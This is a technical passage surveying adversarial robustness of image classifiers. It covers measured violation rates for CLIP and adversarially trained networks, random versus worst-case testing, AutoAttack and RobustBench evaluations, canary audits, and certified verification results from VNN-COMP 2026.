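Image classifiers trained without any defence are not delta-robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports that, under PGD attack at 4/255, undefended CLIP classifies fewer than 4% of images correctly, averaged over 15 datasets. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), AutoAttack reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.00% on ten of 15 datasets, including ImageNet, and to 2.69% on average. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports accuracies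 between 0.00% and 0.23% under AutoAttack on 13 datasets. Where robust accuracy is zero, the violation rate among correctly classified images is 100%.

The two AutoAttack evaluations agree on ImageNet but differ on STL10, another collection of photographs, where one gives 16.23% and the other 0.00%. A different radius or version of CLIP could explain the gap, so the figures are reliable for little more than the order of magnitude.

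Some defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and are applied only at inference. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) proposes one such defence and also tests an older one, TTE. TTE preserved clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell to single digits by a perturbation size of 4/255 and was near zero at 16/255.

### More data or better data

CLIP's results suggest that a large training set does not produce δ-robustness by itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined how training data affects a broader kind of robustness in 36 image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models included ResNet50, trained on labelled images; DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images; and several versions of CLIP and its relative SigLIP.

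The study used six groups of perturbations: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask over the image, manipulations with objects from the COCO dataset, common corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same subjects. These were very different from small changes within an ℓ∞ ball, and the study set no limit on how much a pixel could change. The attacks had no access to the model's gradients. Of the images a model classified correctly, the study measured the share it misclassified after perturbation, averaged over the six groups.

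Across the models, that failure rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. The fitted line goes from 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion, a modest drop for 18,000 times as much data. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points.

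There is some evidence that curating the training data helps. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on curated data, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close to that rate but did not match it, even with roughly 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models, trained on less filtered image-text pairs from the web, did worse than the size of their training sets would predict. Within a given CLIP design, though, more data almost always helped.

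Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of training data matters more than its quantity. That is plausible, but DINOv2 and CLIP also differ in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation. Swin-L-384, trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images, came close to models trained on much more data, which suggests that architecture and training procedure also have a large effect.

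Failure rates under masks don't measure δ-robustness. A mask can change pixels by far more than 8/255, so a failure under a mask doesn't show a violation at that radius. A low failure rate doesn't show that predictions stay constant within the ball either, because no one searched the ball for inputs that change the prediction.

### Why random testing misses the failures

The linear classifier described earlier, with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a score of 0.5, has a robust radius of 0.005. Suppose that a tester adds either +0.005 or −0.005 to each pixel by tossing a coin. Each toss shifts the score by 0.00005 in one direction or the other. The tosses are independent, so the standard deviation of the total shift is

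√10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.005.

The worst perturbation of the same size removes the whole margin of 0.5, which is 100 standard deviations of the change caused by random noise. Random noise has the same effect only if all 10,000 coin tosses reduce the margin, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^3010.

A random sample of noise at ±0.05 per pixel, ten times the robust radius, still has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of changing the label. The noise has to reach ±0.5, half the range from black to white, before about one sample in six changes it.

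For any linear classifier, random noise of ±δ on each pixel shifts the score with a standard deviation of δ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, while the worst perturbation shifts it by δ‖w‖₁. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 if only one pixel matters and √d if all d pixels matter equally. Random testing is therefore least informative for classifiers that combine weak evidence from many pixels. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if perturbations are measured by Euclidean length instead, the gap between random and worst-case perturbations is of the order of √d for every linear classifier.

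Sutton and colleagues prove a similar result for a single input near a flat decision boundary in n dimensions. If the boundary is at a Euclidean distance r and the noise is uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius R, the probability that a sample crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With R five times as large as r, the bound is about 3 in 10^28.

They then tested real networks: the 45 CIFAR-10 networks, two-class networks they trained on Fashion-MNIST and on German traffic signs, and two pretrained ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes. They attacked each image along the gradient, as described above. If the attack succeeded, they tested the image with 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a Euclidean ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the attack's length. An image counted as a failure if any of these perturbations made the network misclassify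 it.

The table gives results for test images. For the two-class networks, the results are medians over pairs of neighbouring classes. The last three columns give shares of the images on which the attack had succeeded.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeds | Random noise, 2× | Random noise, 5× | Random noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
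| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, random noise of the same length as the attack caused a failure on at most 0.26% of the test images for any pair of classes. Noise ten times as long caused a failure on about 40%, but most individual samples still left the label unchanged. Of the 2,000 samples for each image, 4 changed the label of the aeroplane mentioned above and 83 changed the label of a cat. The noise on the cat moved some pixels by more than the entire range from black to white.

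ImageNet pictures have about 50 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, and random noise failed on them far more often, as the theory predicts. (The ImageNet networks also differ in design and in the number of classes, so dimension need not be the only reason.)

However, the flat-boundary formula underestimates how often random testing succeeds. At five times the attack's length, it implies that 2,000 random samples should essentially never find a violation on a CIFAR-10 image, but they found one on 2.6% of images. One likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction and so overstated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half the estimate, several of the 2,000 samples would succeed at ten times the attack's length. Curved boundaries could be another reason. The experiments support the claim that random noise is very inefficient at finding violations, but not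 the exact rate in the theorem.

They also used Euclidean balls, while δ-robustness concerns ℓ∞ balls. The difference is probably minor, because random points in a high-dimensional cube nearly all have about the same Euclidean length and so behave much like random points in a ball. The scale does change, since noise of ±δ per pixel has a Euclidean length of δ√n, which grows with the image's resolution.

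The theory has an exception when two classes touch. Most inputs in high dimensions then lie extremely close to the boundary, and the probability that random noise changes the label does not shrink as the dimension grows. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss the weakness because there is a margin between the data and the boundary. A classifier whose margin is small at most inputs can pass such a test almost perfectly and still violate δ-robustness at nearly all of them.

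Random testing can be evidence for probabilistic robustness. If 2,000 random points in the ball around an image all get the same label as the image, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.15% of the points in the ball get a different label. This is enough for a guarantee about random sensor noise, but it is almost no evidence that every point has the same label.

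## Image classifiers trained to resist perturbations

Adversarial training removes most of the violations seen in undefended networks, but a substantial share remains. At δ = 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 networks keep the correct label under attack on about 79% of the images they classify correctly, while an undefended network does so on almost none. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figure is 76% for the best network on the main public leaderboard.

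### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images, where the loss L is high if the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point of each image's ball instead:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ δ of L(f_θ(x + v), y) ].

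Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues give typical settings for CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random perturbation v from the ball to each one.
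2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent on v, each of which moves every pixel value by 2/255.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

The ball is 16/255 wide, so eight moves are enough to cross it and ten can reach any corner. With the attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The attack has to start over at each step because the weights have changed.

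Training lowers the loss only at the points the attack finds. If the weights reach a state where the gradients are a poor guide to damaging perturbations, the attack fails and the training loss falls, even though those perturbations still exist. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Many recent networks use a variant called TRADES, which minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · D(f(x), f(x + v)),

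where D measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are. The second term ignores the true label and penalises any change in the prediction, so it is closer to δ-robustness than the original formula. A larger β does not necessarily help, though. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised β from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

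The training data had a much larger effect. When Wu and colleagues used only CIFAR-10's training images, the network reached 57% robust accuracy against a 40-step attack. With nine generated images for every real one, it reached 74%, and clean accuracy rose from 77% to 94%. Nearly all the best CIFAR-10 networks now train on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

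Researchers used to test a defence mostly with attacks that they had chosen and tuned themselves. In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and runs four attacks:

- a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size;
- the same method with a different loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores;
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack described earlier;
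- Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses only the network's scores, not its gradients.

Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks with four attacks, counting an image as robust only if all four failed. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

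A common reason was gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The leaderboard RobustBench lists three defences from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% and robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. Another defence passes on only the k largest activations in each layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations those are, so the output jumps and its gradient is of little use to an attacker. AutoAttack reduced that network's robust accuracy to 18.5%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack helped lower it to 7.4%.

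In the documentation for the *RobustBench* leaderboard's software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set three conditions for entry. A defence must generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. It measured a robust accuracy of 71.28% for one network built from differential equations, but adversarial examples made for a related network reduced this to 64.20%. Talluri also cites work showing that TRADES masks gradients under some training settings. RobustBench therefore lists the best-known robust accuracy, the lowest any accepted evaluation has found, next to AutoAttack's result.

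### Current violation rates

In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. In May 2026, the top-ranked ImageNet entry had 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. The last column below shows the violation rate among correctly classified images, calculated with the earlier formula.

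| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First on the leaderboard (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large vision transformer, unlisted (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% |
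| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | First on the leaderboard (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | First on the leaderboard | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |

The unlisted transformer, from Wu and colleagues, has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the table. However, its violation rate is no better than that of the leaderboard's first entry, because its clean accuracy rose by more than its robust accuracy. Violation rates are therefore a better guide than leaderboard ranks to whether a classifier can be assumed δ-robust.

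CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into 100 classes instead of ten, and the violation rate is twice as high. A low rate on ten easily distinguished classes is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on a harder task.

For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a much better network than any on the leaderboard. This very large transformer, trained on a collection of web images called DataComp-1B, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. If its clean accuracy is between 80% and 85%, its violation rate is between about 11% and 16%.

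All these rates are lower bounds and cover only correctly classified images.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks from RobustBench with normally trained ones. The figure captions put robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 27% and 64%, but this range is almost certainly wrong, because the paper's text gives 75.28% for the most robust network and the leaderboard has entries near zero and at 73.71%.

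The 75.28% is also too high. It is AutoAttack's result for MeanSparse, which adds a step to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. An attack that uses an approximate gradient for that step reduced the figure to 73.10%, which puts the network in second place. Bunzel used the leaderboard's AutoAttack column instead of the column for the best known robust accuracy. VanillaBench's figure of 62.12% for MeanSparse on ImageNet comes from the same choice; the leaderboard's documentation gives 58.92%.

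VanillaBench mainly measures how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel compared 41 adversarially trained networks with normally trained networks of exactly the same architecture. The adversarially trained networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate. The average loss was 8.5 points for 30 ImageNet networks and 14.0 points for ten CIFAR-100 networks. Where no exact match was available, Bunzel used a related architecture. Including those pairs lowers the average loss on CIFAR-10 to 7.6 points and raises it on CIFAR-100 to 17.5.

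These averages include many old networks, and newer ones lose less clean accuracy. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 60% for those published in 2020 to 77% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, one robust network from 2023 has a clean accuracy of 92.44%. That is 3.6 points below Bunzel's reference for its architecture (96.0%), but only 2.3 points below RobustBench's normally trained version (94.78%). The robust network was also trained on 20 million generated images. A normally trained network with the same images might do better than either reference, so the true loss could be larger.

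### Larger radii and other kinds of change

Training a classifier at a radius of 8/255 gives no particular reason to expect its label to stay constant within 16/255. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) cites several studies in which defences weakened above the training radius.

Every network fails when δ is large enough. At δ = 0.5, or about 128 grey levels, the ball around any image contains the uniform mid-grey image. The network gives that image a single label, so it can be correct throughout the ball only for images of that class. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common in the test set, which limits robust accuracy to 10% regardless of training.

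RobustBench's ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a single colour value to change by about 128 grey levels, whereas the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows a change of only 8. The corners of that ℓ∞ ball are at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from its centre, so they lie outside the ℓ2 ball. Since neither ball contains the other, constant predictions in one do not imply constant predictions in the other.

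Resistance can partly carry over to attacks not used in training. The large ImageNet transformer in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* beat the previous records for ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks by 14.2 and 12.9 points, although it was not trained against either. But Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, and accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could pick the worst attack for each network. That result depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks were.

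Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy when images change in natural ways. Croce and colleagues tested one ordinary and three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the others between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. One adversarially trained network on their list scores 82.8% on this average, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary one.

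### An audit with planted images

An average over test images can hide a group of images on which a network does much worse. Jung and Szyller looked for such a group with a method from privacy research, in which auditors plant unusual records, called "canaries", in the training data and then test the trained model on them.

Their canaries are training images with a deliberately wrong label. They first train a reference network on the unmodified data. For each image, the wrong label is the class that this network scores highest after the correct one. With m(x) as the correct class's lead over that class, they compute

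m(x) − δ‖∇m(x)‖₁,

which is the formula for the linear case applied to a network: the lead, minus the most that a perturbation could remove if the network were linear near x. They relabel the images with the lowest values, usually 1% of the training set, and train a new network on the result. If the new network has learned a canary's wrong label, they search the ball for a perturbation that brings back the original label.

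With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network learned the wrong labels of 67% of the canaries. The search recovered the original label for 91% of those canaries within 8/255, and for 61% within 4/255. A comparable attack at 8/255 succeeded on 37% of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. For TRADES, the figures at 8/255 were 64% for canaries and 39% for ordinary images. For MART, a variant that puts more weight on misclassified images, they were 89% and 35%. The three methods had robust accuracies within three points of one another, so robust accuracy did not reflect the large differences between their audit results.

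A canary whose original label returns is a real violation of δ-robustness, of the wrong-to-right kind that robust accuracy never counts.

It is less clear that natural images behave this way. The network had to learn a wrong label for an image surrounded by similar images with the right one, so the wrongly labelled region is unsurprisingly small. For TRADES, the recovery rate was 39% for attacks on ordinary images, 52% for canaries with randomly chosen images and labels, and 64% for the selected canaries. Roughly half of the gap between ordinary images and selected canaries therefore seems to come from planting wrong labels, and the other half from selecting vulnerable images. This split is uncertain because the network learned only 18% of the random canaries. The CIFAR-10 networks in the audit also had robust accuracies of only about 50%, well below the current best.

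The selection effect matters more for users of the assumption, because it suggests that the violation rate on a random test set underestimates the rate for images with small margins. An adversary can find such images with little computation, since the score needs only one gradient per image. Users could compute the same score to flag doubtful inputs.

### Scaling and human errors

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the loss to

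A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. Their fit, which also accounts for the quality of the generated images, implied that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% at 8/255. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest training run. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is fragile, and it assumes that methods stay the same.

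The formula was useful at smaller scales. It indicated that earlier networks were too large for their training data. A network trained with the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, but with under a third as many weights, had a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher.

Since then, progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. Wu and colleagues gained 1.3 points over the 2024 record by training a transformer for 10,000 passes. The same architecture had reached only 72.2% after 2,000 passes, so much of the improvement came from additional computation. Web-scale training produced an 11.4-point gain on ImageNet, so there was more room for improvement there.

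Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people could do better. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team labelled those images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

The match is suggestive, but 90.5% is not a measure of human robust accuracy, because the attack searched for perturbations that fool the network. A search aimed at people might find others that fool them more often. The sample was also very small, with only three participants, all from the team that built the network.

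Some attacked images no longer show their original class. Using the labels from the three people and GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. In 39% of those, about 280 images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. A good classifier should not be δ-robust at 8/255 around the originals of such images.

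Invalid images explain only part of the violations. Even if the network had classified all 727 originals correctly, leaving them out would reduce its violation rate from 21% to about 15%.

Robust networks still place the boundaries between classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The networks matched the participants' choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

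The design guarantees the 50% average, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with each choice. The more informative results are that no network did clearly better than the others, and that 17 robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. The experiment shows that a network can be fairly stable around photographs and still have decision boundaries in the wrong places elsewhere. It doesn't measure violations of the assumption, because the pictures aren't small perturbations of photographs.

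### Whether to treat these networks as δ-robust

The case for assuming δ-robustness rests on the best networks, at or below the radius they were trained for. AutoAttack fails on nearly four fifths of the CIFAR-10 images these networks classify correctly. The measurements also look fairly stable, because for seven of the ten highest entries on the leaderboard, no accepted evaluation has improved on AutoAttack's result. Many conclusions people draw from δ-robustness concern random noise, which changes predicted labels far less often than an attack does. Assuming δ-robustness may therefore lead to few wrong conclusions about average behaviour under such noise.

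The assumption is harder to defend when it has to hold for a particular image or for many images together. If each correctly classified image has a 21% chance of being a known violation, the chance that ten independent ones include no known violations is about 9%. An adversary who can choose among images will choose the vulnerable ones. The violation rate is also much higher on CIFAR-100, and the 21% figure is weak evidence about larger radii.

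With α = 1% and β = 21%, the bound 1 − α − β would be 78% of correctly classified images, but 21% is only a lower bound on β. Modeling these networks as δ-robust with a stated rate of exceptions is reasonable, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on that rate, which no attack can provide.

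## Networks whose constancy is proved by a verifier

An upper bound on the violation rate requires proofs. For CIFAR-10 networks trained to make such proofs easier, the strongest verifier proves δ-robustness at about 79% of correctly classified test images for δ = 2/255 and about 62% for δ = 8/255. These networks have much lower clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones, at only 57% for δ = 8/255. The proofs also apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds.

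### Passing intervals through a network

The cheapest kind of proof replaces each input value with the interval of values it can take in the ball, and then computes with intervals instead of numbers. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and let m = a − b + 0.05 be its margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of the only other class. The label is constant in the ball if m is positive at every point of it. At the input (0.6, 0.4), a is 0.2, b is 0 and m is 0.25. With δ = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

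1. x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5].
2. x₁ − x₂ therefore lies in [0, 0.4], and x₁ + x₂ − 1 in [−0.2, 0.2].
3. The ReLU units replace negative values with zero, so a lies in [0, 0.4] and b in [0, 0.2].
4. m is at least 0 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15.

The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails. But no point in the ball has a margin of −0.15, because that would require a = 0, which happens only if x₁ = 0.5, and b = 0.2, which happens only if x₁ = 0.7. Each interval is correct, but a and b can't take their worst values at the same point.

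For a single linear layer, interval bounds are exact and give the same δ‖w‖₁ as in the linear case. The error comes from stacking layers. Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, which can change by at most 2δ, but the interval bound is 4δ. Ten such pairs of layers in a row can overstate the range about a thousandfold.

Better verifiers bound each unit with straight lines instead of constants. When x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, b is at most (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2 + 0.1. Substituting this into m gives

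m ≥ 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.45,

which is at least −0.05 in the ball. The bound is tighter because x₁ now appears once, with a single value. It still doesn't prove that the label is constant.

### Splitting into cases

Only b behaves differently in different parts of the ball, since x₁ − x₂ is never negative there. A verifier can treat the two cases separately:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, b is 0 and m = x₁ − x₂ + 0.05, which is at least 0.05.
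- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, b is x₁ + x₂ − 1 and m = 1.05 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.05.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is δ-robust at this input. The bound is exact, because the margin is 0.05 at (0.5, 0.5).

If each unit is fixed as either on or off, the network is linear, and its smallest margin within the ball is easy to find. But if k units can switch within the ball, there are up to 2^k such cases, or about 10^15 for 50 units.

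In practice, verifiers rarely have to check all the cases. They use a method called branch and bound, which splits on one unit at a time, quickly computes a bound for each half, and drops any half where the bound is already positive. α,β-CROWN combines this method with linear bounds and runs on graphics processors. It won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Given unlimited time, such a verifier either proves the property or finds a point that violates it, but with a time limit it leaves some inputs undecided.

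Verifying inputs together can save time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents a verifier that processes each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then combines balls on which the network behaves similarly and tries to prove the network robust on all of them at once. If that fails, it removes one suspect ball and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the inputs one by one, though a constant-factor speedup doesn't change the exponential worst-case running time.

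### Training for the proof

Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, whereas adversarial training uses the points that an attack finds. The usual method passes intervals through the network to get a lower bound on each margin, then computes the loss as if those bounds were the real margins. Lowering this loss makes the network more robust and the intervals tighter.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the main versions. Training usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually, because the intervals of an untrained network are so wide at the full radius that training becomes unstable. Two newer methods relax the requirement that the loss be an upper bound:

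- SABR passes intervals through the network for a smaller box inside the ball, placed where an attack found a high loss.
- MTL-IBP minimises α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack), so α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure interval training.

A full verifier produces the proofs after training. Intervals work best for training even though they are the loosest of the common bounds, since the network's weights can adapt to make them tight.

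Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method with 300 training runs per dataset and radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached a clean accuracy of 81.96% and a certified accuracy of 64.11%, compared with 79.24% and 62.84% in the original paper. At 8/255, the methods differed little, and even the oldest, pure interval training, reached a certified accuracy of 35.35%.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose their settings using the test set. Using separate validation images instead almost always gave worse results on CIFAR-10. Published certified accuracies are proved correct for the test images, but they probably somewhat overestimate certified accuracy on new images.

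### Networks built from ℓ∞ distances

Another approach is to build a network whose sensitivity is known in advance. The Lipschitz networks of Leino and colleagues required an estimate of how steep the whole network was, and that estimate was loose for ℓ∞ balls. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* avoids the problem by replacing the usual weighted sum in each unit with a distance,

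u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where w and b are the numbers that training adjusts. By the triangle inequality, moving x by at most δ in every coordinate changes its distance from w by at most δ. All outputs of a layer therefore move by at most δ, and the same applies to the next layer, however many there are.

Each class score can then change by at most δ, so the difference between two scores can change by at most 2δ. If the top score is 0.9 and the next is 0.5, the label is constant for every δ below 0.2. Certifying an input takes one ordinary run of the network, with no splitting.

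These networks are hard to train. An ℓ∞ distance depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference, so the gradient is zero for all the others. Training therefore starts with a smoother distance and gradually makes it more like the ℓ∞ distance. A follow-up paper, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), reports a certified accuracy of 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of about 54%. The certified accuracy is several points higher than that of the interval-trained networks above, so the limit of about 35% that those networks seem to have reached does not apply to certified accuracy in general.

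### Proved, refuted and undecided

Certified accuracy alone doesn't show whether a verifier refuted an uncertified image or ran out of time on it. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the clean accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts. The share refuted is the clean accuracy minus the certified accuracy and the timeouts, since an image that the network misclassifies fails at once. The MNIST row is a network from Kaulen and colleagues, who give no separate figure for timeouts.

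The first four columns of figures are shares of all test images. The last column gives the range for the violation rate among correctly classified images.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% | 94.0% | – | – | at most 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 13.1–20.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 12.6–29.4% |
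| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% | 35.6–37.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide network | 57.7% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 1.3% | 37.8–40.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 26.8–32.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide network | 41.9% | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 22.8–32.3% |

Over the 60,000 queries for the last six networks, the verifier proved 42%, refuted 14% and left 5% undecided. The networks had misclassified the other 39% from the start. (Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, so it is much smaller than ImageNet.)

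A network with lower certified accuracy is not necessarily less robust, as the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 show. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, partly because it is harder to verify. The verifier refuted about the same share of images for both networks but left more undecided for the wide one. The true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the other, so the wide one may well be more robust.

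These figures can be used as β in the bound 1 − α − β. With α = 1% and a radius of 2/255, a theorem that assumes δ-robustness would hold at no fewer than 78% of the images that the narrower network classifies correctly. At 8/255, it would hold at no fewer than 61%. The best adversarially trained network is probably the better classifier at 8/255, but attacks alone can't establish such a guarantee for it.

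Raising the time limit per image would resolve some of the undecided cases, but verification would take much longer. For the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds per image and 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Both limits led to the same conclusions about which settings were best. Most of the extra time is evidently spent on a small number of hard images.

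### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 59% of the main track's 3,373 queries, refuted it in 35%, and left about 6% undecided. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. It decided only 56 fewer queries than the winner and received no penalty for a wrong answer.

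The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small transformers, 1/255 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
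| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Hard cases from Kaulen's six networks | – | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every query on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but ran out of time on more than a third of the queries on transformers with about 70,000. Some of the VGG16 queries change only a single pixel, so few ReLU units can switch between active and inactive. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units.

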